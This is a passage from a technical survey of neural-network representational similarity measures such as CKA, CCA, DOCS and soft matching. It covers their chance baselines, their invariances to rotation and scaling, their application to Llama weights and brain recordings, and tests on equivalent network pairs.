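Shuffling and debiasing correct for having a limited number of inputs. They leave in place the underestimate that Chun and colleagues found when an experiment records only some of a brain's neurons. The denominator of CKA compares each representation with itself, so it includes the product of every neuron with itself. These products are always positive, and they make up a larger share of the total when there are fewer neurons. The denominator is then too large and the score too low. If all neurons have equal variance,

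debiased CKA ≈ true CKA / √( (1 + (D_X − 1)/N_X)(1 + (D_Y − 1)/N_Y) )

Here N_X and N_Y are the numbers of recorded neurons, and D_X and D_Y are the effective dimensions of the full populations. With 200 neurons recorded from each of two perfectly matched populations of effective dimension 300, the debiased CKA is about 1/(1 + 299/200) = 0.40 instead of 1.

Chun and colleagues built an estimator that also leaves out the products of a neuron with itself. They tested it on recordings from three visual areas in two monkeys by comparing separate sets of electrodes within the same area, where the true CKA should be 1 on average. Ordinary and debiased CKA were well below 1 and changed with the number of electrodes, while the new estimator was close to 1 even with few electrodes. When they compared the two monkeys, the new estimator gave about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for the intermediate area V4 and 0.3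 for the later area IT.

They criticize Murphy and colleagues for treating debiased CKA as if it removed sensitivity to the number of neurons. Debiased CKA is zero on random matrices of every width because it corrects for the sampling of inputs. When the true similarity is above zero, the number of recorded neurons still affects the score. The brain regions in Murphy and colleagues' main comparison had between 112 and 997 voxels on average, so differences between regions may partly reflect their sizes. Murphy and colleagues' comparisons of layers within one region are safer, because the region's factor in the formula is the same for every layer.

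Researchers can usually record every neuron in an artificial network. With the extra correction, however, Chun and colleagues' estimator measures the similarity of two infinitely large populations rather than that of the recorded neurons. In such populations, independent noise in the individual neurons averages out and only the shared signal remains. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues with a shared signal, the estimator therefore stayed near its maximum at every width, far above debiased CKA.

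The formula also casts doubt on another of Gröger and colleagues' checks. They passed the same Gaussian inputs through two random linear networks, which they regard as unrelated, and found a calibrated CKA of zero. Chun and colleagues use the same construction as an example of perfectly aligned populations. Their formula gives a debiased CKA near zero only if the inputs have many more dimensions than the layers have neurons. Wider random layers roughly preserve the dot products between inputs, so the two networks' Gram matrices are similar.

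Kang and colleagues explain that when an experiment records fewer neurons, the weaker principal directions blend into one another and no longer line up with those of the other system, which lowers both CKA and SVCCA. This can reverse the ranking of two models by their similarity to the brain. In a simulation with 200 stimuli and 30 recorded neurons, one model matched the brain mainly on the brain's three strongest directions and another on the next three. The second model had the higher SVCCA score on the full population, but the first had the higher score on the recorded neurons. Chun and colleagues' formula suggests that debiased CKA would usually keep two fully recorded models in the right order, because the error from the brain's side multiplies both scores by the same factor.

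Kang and colleagues estimate the full-population similarity by assuming that the variances of the principal directions follow a power law. In simulations with a true similarity of 1, their estimates were close to 1 with only about 20 neurons. For 20 of the 103 neurons recorded in visual area V2, the estimates were consistently higher than the uncorrected scores, but the true similarities are unknown.

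Noisy measurements need another correction. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) estimates the denominator of CKA from pairs of different observations of the same scene, so that noise specific to one observation cancels on average.

### Grouped examples

The shuffle test assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the rows would be equally likely if the two representations were unrelated. Frames from the same video, tokens from the same sentence, and neighboring positions in an image all break this assumption. Treating tokens or positions as separate examples helps CCA with wide layers, but it makes the shuffle test less reliable.

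Suppose a researcher shows two networks 100 videos of ten identical frames each, and each network maps every video to its own direction. Within each network, all directions are perpendicular and all responses are equally long. Both Gram matrices then contain ones for frames of the same video and zeros elsewhere, so ordinary and debiased CKA are both 1. The effective dimension is 99, so shuffling the frames gives an average CKA of 99/999 = 0.10, and p takes its smallest possible value. But the networks' responses have in common only which frames belong to the same video. How the networks relate different videos doesn't affect the score, because the videos are orthogonal inputs.

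Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for grouped data. Shuffling whole videos, with each video's frames kept together, tests whether the networks relate the videos to one another in similar ways. In this example, every such shuffle leaves CKA at 1, so p is 1, which reveals the problem. Shuffling frames only within each video tests whether the networks agree about the differences between its frames. Examples with unequal weights also violate exchangeability. For these, Bavaud averages over random rotations instead of reorderings to derive the first four moments of CKA's chance distribution, which describe its mean, spread and shape.

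## Deciding whether a constant score is a fault: activations and weights

An index that gives 1 to every pair of orthogonal matrices is wrong only if the differences it ignores matter. Researchers disagree about which differences matter, and the answer also depends on whether the matrices hold activations or weights. The next layer can undo a rotation of a layer's activations, but rotating the layer's weights usually changes what it computes.

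### What counts as a difference

Raghu and colleagues define a layer as the space that its neurons' activity vectors span, so an invertible linear transformation of those vectors does not change the layer. To test whether single neurons matter, they took the 20 directions that SVCCA ranked highest in a fully connected layer. Keeping only the 100 neurons most important to those directions made the network less accurate than keeping the 20 directions themselves, which suggests that each direction is spread over five or more neurons on average.

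Kornblith and colleagues want an index to ignore only rotations and uniform scaling. Stretching some directions more than others changes how a network trains. But a fixed rotation of the activations leaves the distribution of training trajectories unchanged if the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, such as independent normal draws. Rotations also preserve the distances between examples, which methods such as image style transfer use.

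Khosla and Williams (2023) take the strictest position in *Soft Matching Distance*. They want an index whose score stays the same when the neurons are reordered but changes when the representation is rotated. Neuroscientists have long described individual neurons by what they respond to. The classic example is the discovery that neurons in a cat's visual cortex respond to edges of particular orientations. Many different sets of neurons can produce the same distances between examples, so a rotation-invariant index cannot test whether two networks contain the same neurons.

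Their index matches the neurons of X with those of Y and averages the correlations of the matched pairs. If the widths are equal, each neuron gets one partner. If they differ, a neuron can divide its weight among several partners:

soft matching score = max_P Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ corr(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The entries of P are at least 0, each row sums to 1/p₁, and each column sums to 1/p₂. Every neuron in a network must therefore be included with equal weight.

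Two changes to the network Z = [x y], which has one neuron for color and one for shape, show how the three positions differ. The first makes the shape neuron ten times as strong. The second rotates the two neurons by 45 degrees, so that one separates red circles from blue squares and the other separates red squares from blue circles.

| Z compared with | CCA | Linear CKA | Soft matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
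| Z with its neurons in the other order | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Z with the shape neuron multiplied by 10 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Z rotated by 45 degrees | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |

The stretch changes the CKA score, and the rotation changes the soft matching score. An index that stays constant under every rotation and every rescaling of individual neurons cannot be stricter than CCA. Kornblith and colleagues point out that every invertible linear transformation is a rotation, followed by a rescaling of individual neurons and another rotation, so such an index stays constant under all invertible linear transformations.

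Khosla and Williams report that the tuning of single neurons is preserved above chance in deep layers of artificial and biological networks. This is compatible with the experiment by Raghu and colleagues, because neurons can match better than chance while much of the information is still spread across many of them. The choice of index depends on the question. A researcher can ignore rotations when asking whether a later linear layer could use two representations interchangeably, but not when asking whether two networks both have a neuron for curved edges.

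### A score of 1 on activations

Two orthogonal activation matrices of the same size always differ by a rotation of the neurons, so 1 is the correct score for someone who considers rotations irrelevant.

However, the score gives very little information about the networks. The rotation that links the matrices fits these n examples and may fail on new ones, as with the invertible map in Theorem 1. The remedy is a different set of inputs in which some examples are more alike than others. Switching to an index that is sensitive to rotations would produce a range of scores, but those scores would be relevant to the question about individual neurons instead.

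### Why weights are different

A weight matrix W with d rows and m columns maps a vector of d numbers to the inputs of m neurons. Column j holds the incoming weights of neuron j. Each neuron then applies a nonlinear function to its own weighted sum, and this step ties each column to a particular neuron.

Take a layer with two inputs, a and b, whose neurons output 0 when their weighted sum is negative. If the weight matrix W is the identity, the neurons compute max(a, 0) and max(b, 0). Rotating the columns of W by 45 degrees gives neurons that compute max((a + b)/√2, 0) and max((a − b)/√2, 0). The first pair bends where a or b is zero, and the second where a = −b or a = b, so no later linear layer can turn one pair into the other. Yet linear CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance all score the two weight matrices as identical.

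Orthogonal weight matrices can therefore score 1 despite real differences, and Min and Wang designed DOCS (Distribution of Cosine Similarity) to detect those differences. They compare weights because activations can be misleading in language models. Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for such models, adds its output to its input and passes on the sum. Successive layers thus receive similar inputs, and their activations can look alike even if their weights are very different.

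### How DOCS works

DOCS compares two matrices X and Y column by column:

1. Compute the cosine of the angle between every column of X and every column of Y.
2. For each column of X, keep the largest absolute cosine with any column of Y. Do the same for each column of Y.
3. Fit a Gumbel distribution to each of the two lists by maximum likelihood, and keep its location parameter u, the value at which the fitted curve peaks.
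4. Average the two values of u.

The Gumbel distribution describes the largest of many random draws. Min and Wang chose it because it closely fitted the largest cosines between layers 4 and 8 of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Taking the maximum matters more than the fit, since the comparison of the model's layers no longer showed a clear pattern when they averaged all the cosines instead.

DOCS ignores the order of the columns and the overall scale of each matrix. It is also symmetric because it averages the two lists of maxima. The paper's proof treats these lists as identical, but they generally differ.

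The location parameter u mostly reflects the typical column, so a few excellent matches barely change it. Suppose 90 percent of the columns have a best cosine of 0.06 and the other 10 percent are exact copies, with a cosine of 1. The maximum likelihood fit gives u = 0.07, while the mean would be 0.15. DOCS could therefore fail to detect that a tenth of a layer's neurons were copied.

Steps 1 and 2 closely resemble Khosla and Williams's semi-matching, which pairs each neuron of one network with its most similar partner in the other. They object that this makes a wide network look similar to everything. In the four-picture example, the color neuron and the shape neuron have a correlation of 0, but each has a semi-matching score of 1 with Z, which contains both. Their soft matching scores with Z are 0.5, because half of Z has no counterpart. DOCS reduces this problem by searching in both directions,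 and the problem doesn't arise in the same form when both matrices have the same number of columns, as in the experiments on Llama.

### The theorem and the range of scores

The main theorem about DOCS uses the tall pair from earlier, the first m columns of the identity and a normalized Hadamard matrix padded with zeros. For any n of at least 2, m is the largest power of two that does not exceed n. The nonzero entries of Y are all 1/√m or −1/√m, so every column of X has an absolute cosine of 1/√m with every column of Y:

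‖X − Y‖ = √(2m) and DOCS(X, Y) = 1/√m

For the 4 by 4 pair worked through earlier, DOCS is 0.5. CKA gives the same pair 1.

For square matrices, 1/√m is also the lowest score DOCS can give. The squared cosines between a unit vector and the m columns of an orthogonal matrix add up to 1, so the largest must be at least 1/m. The lowest possible score for the 3 by 3 examples, which scored 0.88 and 0.76, was therefore 0.58 rather than 0.

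Unrelated matrices normally score higher than this minimum. The cosine between a fixed direction and a random one in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, and DOCS takes the largest of m absolute cosines. Its chance score is about t/√d, where t is chosen so that, on average, one of the m cosines exceeds t standard deviations in absolute value. In 4,096 dimensions, with 14,336 columns, t is 3.98 and the chance score is 3.98/64 = 0.06. With 1,024 dimensions and 4,096 columns, it is 0.11. DOCS scores from models of different sizes need to be corrected for this difference before they are compared.

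### Results on Llama 3.1 8B

Min and Wang applied eight indices to the MLP-up matrices of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Each matrix connects the model's 4,096 internal coordinates to the 14,336 neurons of one layer. They transposed the stored matrices so that the columns correspond to neurons, giving 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns.

The heat maps for regression and both CCA summaries looked like noise. SVCCA and linear CKA showed blocks of similar neighboring layers, but also stripes and blocks elsewhere. DOCS gave the clearest diagonal band, and layers 7 to 12 formed a cluster with scores about twice as high as elsewhere.

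They also computed a Gini coefficient for each heat map, leaving out the comparison of each layer with itself. The coefficient is the average gap between pairs of scores from the same row, divided by twice the row's mean, so it is 0 if all the scores are equal.

| Index | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Regression and both CCA summaries | 0.0098 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 0.0186 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 0.0225 |
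| Linear CKA | 0.0488 |
| Linear HSIC | 0.0617 |
| DOCS | 0.0745 |

Min and Wang attribute the weaker patterns of the other indices to the near-orthogonality of the weights. For regression and CCA, the matrix shape is enough to explain them. Both indices must give the same score to every pair of full-rank matrices with more columns than rows, so any pattern in those heat maps comes from numerical error.

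The Gini coefficient also favors indices with low chance scores. Scores of 0.06 and 0.12 have a coefficient of 0.17. Adding 0.72 to both leaves the gap between them unchanged but lowers the coefficient to 0.02. So a higher coefficient for DOCS than for CKA doesn't establish that DOCS separates layers better.

When applied to the weights of Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, DOCS showed that layer 9 closely resembles layer 25, layer 10 resembles layer 26, layer 11 resembles layer 27, and so on, as if the developers had copied a block of layers. CKA on the same layers' activations showed no such correspondence for any of three inputs. But this comparison changes both the index and the data, and CKA might have shown the same pattern if applied to the weights. The result therefore supports looking at weights more than it supports choosing DOCS over CKA.

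### Where the CKA scores of 0.78 come from

Many of the CKA scores between MLP-up matrices lie between 0.78 and 0.80. Min and Wang think orthogonality is the likely cause. But if the 4,096 rows were orthogonal and equally long, every score would be 1. The 14,336 columns cannot all be orthogonal, since a 4,096-dimensional space has at most 4,096 mutually orthogonal directions.

A calculation that is not in their paper gives a simpler explanation. The chance formula for two matrices of independent random numbers, with n = 4,096 rows and p = 14,336 columns each, gives

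chance CKA = p/(n + p + 1) = 14,336/18,433 = 0.778

This is the lower end of the observed range. The two explanations are related, because pairs of rows in a wide random matrix are nearly orthogonal, with cosines of about 0.008. But each row has 4,095 such cosines, and their squares add up to 0.29, so the CKA is 1/1.29 = 0.78 instead of 1.

Chance can also produce stripes in a heat map. For unrelated matrices, the expected CKA is √(D_X D_Y)/(n − 1), where D_X and D_Y are the effective dimensions of the two layers. Because each layer contributes its own factor, a layer with a low effective dimension will have low scores with all the others, which appear as a dark row and column.

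Trained weights are not independent random numbers, so the match with 0.778 doesn't prove that the scores are due to chance. If the weights' variance is less evenly spread than that of random numbers, the chance score is lower and a score of 0.78 could reflect real similarity. Shuffling the 4,096 rows of one matrix and recomputing the scores would settle this. The original scores would be due to chance if the new ones stayed near 0.78, but the layers would have something in common if the scores fell well below it.

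Min and Wang applied all eight indices to a copy of the model with random weights, and every heat map looked fairly random, including the one for DOCS. The similarity DOCS found between neighboring layers in the trained model is therefore not an artifact of the index. But trained weights may have a different effective dimension from random ones, so this comparison does not settle whether the CKA scores of 0.78 are due to chance.

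### Measuring how orthogonal the weights are

To support their explanation, Min and Wang measured the average absolute cosine between different columns of each 4,096 × 4,096 query and output matrix in the model's attention layers. For comparison, they built matrices of the form I + θv1ᵀ, where v is a vector of random normal numbers and a small θ keeps the matrix close to the identity. Most of the model's matrices had a lower average cosine than the comparison matrix with θ = 0.003, so they concluded that the weights are highly orthogonal.

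A matrix of random numbers would pass this test too. The table gives the values that follow from the definitions, along with the effective dimension. The effective dimension determines how close CKA is to being constant, and it is 4,096 for an orthogonal matrix.

| Matrix, 4,096 by 4,096 | Average absolute cosine | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.005 | 0.093 | about 110 |
| θ = 0.003 | 0.036 | about 660 |
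| θ = 0.002 | 0.016 | about 1,950 |
| Independent random numbers | 0.012 | about 2,050 |
| θ = 0.001 | 0.004 | about 3,800 |

Two random matrices of this size have a CKA of 0.5, so a low average cosine doesn't show that CKA is stuck at 1. The columns of the comparison matrix with θ = 0.003 all share the direction v, so the matrix is far from orthogonal in the sense that matters for CKA. That direction barely affects any single cosine but accounts for a large part of the squared variance. Effective dimension is the better measurement here, and it takes no more computation.

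### The tenfold advantage

Min and Wang also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with its instruction-tuned version and with a copy with random weights. For the MLP-up and MLP-down matrices in each layer, they divided the base model's similarity to the tuned version by its similarity to the random copy. This ratio was about ten times as high for DOCS as for the other indices, which they took as evidence that DOCS is better at capturing meaningful similarity.

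Most of this advantage follows from the chance scores. The denominator is the similarity between trained and random weights, which should be about 0.06 for DOCS and 0.78 for CKA. Since neither index can exceed 1, the ratio can reach 16 for DOCS but only 1.29 for CKA, however well CKA detects related models.

The lower end of the range gives a similar result. All DOCS scores between base and instruction-tuned matrices exceeded 0.7. Suppose that each column has a cosine of 0.7 with its counterpart and is otherwise random. The DOCS ratio is then 0.7/0.062 = 11.3, while the expected CKA of 0.89 gives a ratio of 0.89/0.78 = 1.14. The DOCS ratio is about ten times larger, even though the relationship is easy to detect with either index. Calibrating both indices, as Gröger and colleagues do, would remove this difference, because on either index the random copy would score about 0 and identical weights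 would score 1.

### Baselines for attention heads

Researchers who compare weights have begun to report such baselines. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the attention heads of a 67-million-parameter language model, the parts that move information between words, read from the same directions. It compares two heads by the cosine between the Gram matrices of their weights, which is linear CKA without centering.

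Each head has 128 dimensions in a model with 768 coordinates. They derived the expected score of two random heads:

128/(768 + 128 + 1) = 128/897 = 0.1427

This is the chance formula for CKA again, with n = 768 and p = 128, and it agreed with the average over 1,000 simulated pairs. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the matrices were also weighted by the variance of the data. No formula covers that case, so its baseline came from simulation.

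In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues examined, most heads read from directions that overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly less, and wrote to directions that overlapped slightly more than random ones. They call both effects very weak. Without the random baseline, a reader might have taken an overlap of 0.14 as a sign that the heads share part of their input.

The baseline may be slightly too high. The derivation uses one random matrix per head, but the measured Gram matrices come from the product of two, a read matrix and a write matrix. Multiplying two random matrices spreads the variance less evenly, which lowers the chance score to about 0.125 before any weighting by data. This 0.02 gap matters because the observed differences are also small.

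The same paper illustrates how much baselines can vary between related measurements. Its method splits each weight matrix into simple pieces, each the product of an output vector u and an input vector v. To check whether two runs find the same pieces, Bushnaq and colleagues took each piece's highest cosine with any piece from the other run and averaged these values, much as DOCS does.

| What they compared | Two trained runs | Untrained baseline |
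|---|---|---|
| Output vectors u | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Input vectors v | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Whole pieces | 0.28 | 0.01 |

The score for whole pieces is lower than the other two, but it is 23 times its baseline, while the others are about four times theirs. A whole piece has many more entries than a single vector, so chance matches are much weaker.

### Rotating a model's coordinates

DOCS is sensitive to rotations of the weights, but some of these rotations have no effect on what a model computes. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2026) describes them for the common transformer design that Llama also uses. Before each step, such a model rescales its vector of internal coordinates to a fixed length. A rotation doesn't change the length, so rotating before or after the rescaling gives the same result. Any weights in the rescaling step must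 first be merged into the matrices that follow. If we then rotate the vectors that represent words and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to the coordinates, the new model gives the same output for every input.

This change multiplies each column of an MLP-up matrix W by a rotation U, giving UW. The DOCS score between W and itself is 1, but between W and UW, for a random U, it is about 0.06, the same as for an unrelated model. Min and Wang left out invariance to invertible transformations, arguing that nobody expects weight matrices to undergo them. That is reasonable for transformations that mix the neurons, but this one mixes the neurons' input coordinates.

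CKA on the same matrices also falls, from 1 to about 0.78, because it is unchanged by rotations that mix columns but not by rotations that mix rows. If the matrices are transposed so that each neuron is a row, CKA is unchanged by exactly the rotations that preserve the function, but the two models' neurons must then be in the same order.

This matters most when comparing two models trained from different random starting points. Their coordinates are unrelated, so a low DOCS score between them is not evidence that they work differently. Layers of a single model share one set of coordinates, so a rotation changes both layers' matrices in the same way and leaves DOCS unchanged. A fine-tuned model also starts from its base model's coordinates.

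Zhang and Goldstein show that, even within one model, one can also rotate an attention head's value columns among themselves without changing what the head computes, as long as the output matrix undoes the rotation. These columns don't belong to particular neurons. If a head has 128 perpendicular columns of equal length, a random rotation lowers the DOCS score between the original and rotated value matrices from 1 to roughly 0.24. Min and Wang used DOCS on value matrices and found clusters of similar layers in the middle and at the end of several models. High scores within these clusters still indicate shared columns, but layers outside them may be more alike than their scores suggest.

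### Random rotations as the null hypothesis

Zhang and Goldstein use these rotations to detect copied models. Their method asks whether the rotation that best aligns two models looks like a random one:

1. Take the matrices that represent words as vectors, E and E′, and keep the words that both models have.
2. Find the rotation Ũ that brings the two as close together as possible. This is the Procrustes problem.
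3. Find the reordering of coordinates P that is most like Ũ, and let c be the sum of the entries of Ũ that P selects.
4. Bound the p-value by n! × exp(−c²/2), where n is the number of coordinates.

If the models are unrelated, Ũ should be equally likely to be any rotation. Zhang and Goldstein prove this for the case where one matrix has independent, normally distributed entries. For a random rotation and a fixed P, c behaves like a standard normal variable, which explains the factor exp(−c²/2). The factor n! accounts for choosing the best of all reorderings.

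This works after long training because the loss is the same for every rotated version of a model. The gradient of the loss along those rotations is therefore zero, so simple gradient descent never moves a model in these directions. The argument is only approximate for AdamW, the most widely used optimizer, because AdamW scales the step for each weight separately.

The method was tested on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has n = 896 coordinates. The model's word vectors were replaced with zeros, and training continued with a different vocabulary. For this n, c must exceed about 102 for the bound to fall below 1. After 1.6 billion tokens, c was 94.5, which is not significant. After 3.3 billion, c was 179.6, for a p-value near 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰, and the method matched 828 of the 896 coordinates. From 4.8 billion on, it matched all of them.

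If someone has disguised a copy with a general rotation, step 3 finds no good reordering and the p-value is not significant. The method can then use Ũ itself to align the remaining matrices before comparing them. The same alignment would restore the copy's DOCS score.

In a control experiment, Zhang and Goldstein trained four models from two random starting points on two data sets. The method linked the models that shared a starting point, even when they were trained on different data, but found no significant link between models trained on the same data from different starting points.

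## Testing on equivalent pairs

An equivalent pair is two representations that a researcher knows in advance to be the same in the respect that matters. If an index gives such a pair a low similarity score, it is measuring something else. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that if a group of transformations defines the equivalence, an index should be invariant to exactly those transformations. The equivalence is certain when one representation is a copy made by rotating the other's matrix, but it is only a reasonable assumption when the representations come from two networks trained from different random starting points.

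### Constructed copies

The easiest way to get an equivalent pair is to copy an activation matrix X and change the copy in a way that should not matter. You can then compute the score between X and the changed copy. The table gives the correct scores for a centered X with more examples than neurons, where h is the linear HSIC of X with itself. The last column is for a matrix A that stretches some directions more than others.

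| Index | Neurons reordered | Rotated, XQ | Doubled, 2X | Stretched, XA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, regression R² and PWCCA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA, ordinary or debiased | 1 | 1 | 1 | usually below 1 |
| Linear HSIC | h | h | 4h | usually not h |
| Procrustes distance | 0 | 0 | ‖X‖ | above 0 |
| RSA, Euclidean then Spearman | 1 | 1 | 1 | usually below 1 |
| RSA, Pearson then Spearman | 1 | usually below 1 | 1 | usually below 1 |
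| Mutual k-nearest-neighbor | 1 | 1 | 1 | usually below 1 |
| Soft matching score | 1 | usually below 1 | 1 | usually below 1 |

A different result usually means a mistake in the code, such as swapping rows and columns. Adding a constant to each neuron's activations is a useful extra check, because it changes the linear CKA score only if the code doesn't center the data. Rounding can also change the result. Kornblith and colleagues warn that CCA is sensitive to small changes when a matrix has some directions far weaker than others, so a very uneven A can push the computed score below 1.

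PWCCA is not invariant to rotation, but it passes the whole first row because X and XQ span the same space. Invariance requires that s(XQ, Z) = s(X, Z) for every other matrix Z. In the four-picture example, x responds to color, y responds to shape, and w is the product of x and y. Suppose X has the neurons x and x + y, and Z has the neurons x and w. The canonical correlations between X and Z are 1 and 0. PWCCA gives 0.67 for X and Z, but 0.50 after a 45-degree rotation of X. A researcher should therefore also compare both the original and the rotated copy with a third matrix and check that the two scores agree.

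An index can pass these checks without being able to tell representations apart. A function that returned 1 for every pair of matrices would pass wherever the table requires a 1, and it would also pass the comparison with a third matrix. Linear CKA returns 1 for all orthogonal inputs, and CCA returns 1 for all sufficiently wide layers. Testing on copies can reveal that an index reacts to changes it should ignore, but not whether it reacts to any others.

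### Matching layers across random starting points

Kornblith and colleagues proposed testing a similarity index on trained networks that have the same architecture and differ only in their random starting points. Each layer of one network should be most similar to the same layer of another. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, computed the similarity between all their layers on the 50,000 training images, and counted how often a layer's closest match in another network was the same layer. They left out the final layer, which gives the class scores. For the two asymmetric indices, regression and PWCCA, they added the similarity values from both directions.

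| Index | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| Regression R² | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

Guessing among the nine remaining layers would be right 11 percent of the time. The low CCA scores probably reflect the widths of the layers. The first two layers have 16,384 neurons each, so the mean squared correlation between either of them and an unrelated narrower layer is about 16,384/49,999 = 0.33. Two unrelated layers of 2,304 neurons score only 0.05. A narrow layer can therefore score higher with an early layer, just because that layer is wide, than with its true counterpart. An index that matched every layer to the same early layer would be right one time in nine, and less often if it matched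 the two widest layers to each other.

The test gave different results on Transformers, where all layers have the same width. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten encoders on English-to-German translation and compared their 12 sublayers. The researchers tested the activations after each of the four operations in a sublayer. Guessing would be right 8 percent of the time.

| Index | Normalization | Scaling | Attention or feed-forward | Residual addition |
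|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 87.8% | 87.8% | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| PWCCA | 88.5% | 88.9% | 96.1% | 87.0% |
| Regression R² | 78.1% | 83.7% | 76.0% | 36.9% |
| Linear CKA | 78.6% | 95.6% | 86.0% | 73.6% |
| CKA, Gaussian kernel | 92.3% | 96.5% | 89.1% | 98.1% |

Every index did far better than guessing, and linear CKA did worse than CCA at three of the four positions. The large gap on the convolutional networks is therefore evidence that CCA fails when layers are wide and differ in width, not that CKA is better in general. Gaussian CKA in the table uses a kernel width of 0.4 times the median distance between examples.

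The scaling step multiplies each channel by its own learned number. This is an invertible linear transformation, so CCA gives the same result before and after it, while the accuracy of linear CKA rises from 78.6 to 95.6 percent. Networks with different starting points evidently learn similar scales, and CCA cannot use this information.

### Later matching tests

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with ten copies each of three image networks: ResNet18, VGG16 and a 10-layer convolutional network. Their own index computes the cosine similarity between every pair of images, keeps only each image's strongest links, and compares the resulting graphs. It matched layers more accurately than linear CKA. Keeping only the strongest links also improved the Gaussian and cosine versions of CKA.

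The graph index still matched more than 84 percent of ResNet18's layers with only five images. Five images give only ten pairwise similarities, so the test may be easy to pass. Suppose every pair of images has cosine similarity c in one layer and c′ in another. The index is then highest when c = c′, whichever images are used. It could therefore match layers by their typical level of similarity, without comparing the similarities between particular pairs of images.

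A researcher can check for this by shuffling one network's examples and repeating the match. If the accuracy stays high, the index is matching layers by general properties such as their average cosine, so a high score doesn't show that two layers respond to the inputs the same way.

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) reports that CKA and a version of it that corrects for similarities already present in the input images both matched every layer correctly across five ResNet-18 networks. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) reports that CKA separated the layers of two BERT language models better than Procrustes distance did.

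Lin and Kriegeskorte (2023), in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, examined how much of the distance information the test needs. They trained ten copies of a nine-layer convolutional network and computed the distances between 62 images in every layer. They then identified each layer of one copy by comparing its distances with the average for each layer of the other nine. Before comparing, they set distances below a lower threshold to 0 and those above an upper threshold to 1, with a gradual transition in between. Thresholds far apart keep most of the distance information, while close thresholds keep little more than which images are neighbors.

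The two kinds of setting identified layers about equally well when there was little noise, but keeping the full range of distances worked better as noise increased. Settings that recorded only the very closest neighbors could do significantly worse, which is a reason to be cautious about neighbor scores with a small k.

Lin and Kriegeskorte ran the same test on fMRI scans of 24 people who had seen the 62 images, identifying eight visual regions in one person from the data of the others. They again found no significant difference between neighbor-based and distance-based settings, and that the very local settings did worse. The best result came from ignoring differences among the smallest 40 percent of distances and among the largest 35 percent, although many other settings came close.

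### Recovering a known model

Neuroscientists often rank image networks by how well they predict recordings from a monkey's visual cortex, but the scores can be very close. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) found that the scores of very different networks had a standard deviation below 0.03 in three of the four visual areas they examined. Either the networks are equally good models of the brain, or the method can't distinguish between them.

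To find out, Han and colleagues replaced the brain with a network whose architecture they knew. The six candidates were the convolutional networks AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, the recurrent network CORnet-S, the transformer ViT-B/32, and MLP-Mixer, which applies fully connected layers to image patches. In each run, one architecture supplied the target, and the candidate with the same architecture was usually a copy with different initial weights. For MLP-Mixer, the target and candidate had identical weights. The team used 3,200 images of synthetic objects and sampled 3,000 neurons from each target layer to imitate the limited coverage of brain recordings.

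For regression, they predicted each target neuron from a candidate's layer, measured the correlation on held-out images, and took the median over neurons. The right architecture usually had the highest median, but not for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. In one case CORnet-S predicted ResNet18 best, so a researcher would have wrongly concluded that the target had recurrent connections.

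Han and colleagues found that CKA gave the right architecture the highest score for every target they tested, but other candidates sometimes scored nearly as high. This happened even when the target was MLP-Mixer, whose CKA with itself would be exactly 1 if all the target's neurons were included. When they did include all the neurons, the right architecture led by a wide margin for the other targets too.

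They also measured how the choice of images affects the result, using

identifiability = (matching score − mean of other scores) / (matching score + mean of other scores)

Identifiability was higher for photographs and synthetic objects than for images of texture and noise, even in early layers. But the texture set had only 135 images, while the others had at least 3,000. For two unrelated layers with an effective dimension of 30, the chance score of ordinary CKA is 30/134 = 0.22 on 135 images and 0.01 on 3,000. A higher chance score raises all the candidates' scores and reduces identifiability, so part of the difference may come from the number of images. Using debiased CKA on equally large sets would separate the effect of image type from the effect of set size.

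The results were worse when no candidate had exactly the target's architecture, as is surely the case with a brain. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three targets, to see whether they could tell from the scores which family each target belonged to. Scores varied widely within each family. With CKA, the two families' scores did not differ significantly for one layer of VGG13 and seven of ResNet34, both convolutional networks, and for seven layers of the transformer ViT-L/16. With regression, the numbers of such layers were three, six and one.

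An index can fail this test without being faulty, because two architectures trained on the same images may learn nearly the same representation, and the index should then give them nearly the same score. The test shows that a high score is weak evidence about architecture. It shows that the index is faulty only if the activations differ in a way the index should detect.

### Equivalent codes for symmetric stimuli

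An index can also fail in the opposite way, by separating two representations that serve the same purpose equally well. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four neurons that encode a direction on a circle. Neuron i responds most strongly to its preferred direction θᵢ, and its activity for a direction x is max(cos(x − θᵢ), 0). The preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, starting at an arbitrary angle φ.

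If the stimuli are the four directions 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the responses to neighboring stimuli have a dot product of sin φ cos φ. When φ = 0, each stimulus activates one neuron, and the Gram matrix is the identity. When φ = 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two neurons equally, and the dot product for neighbors is 0.5.

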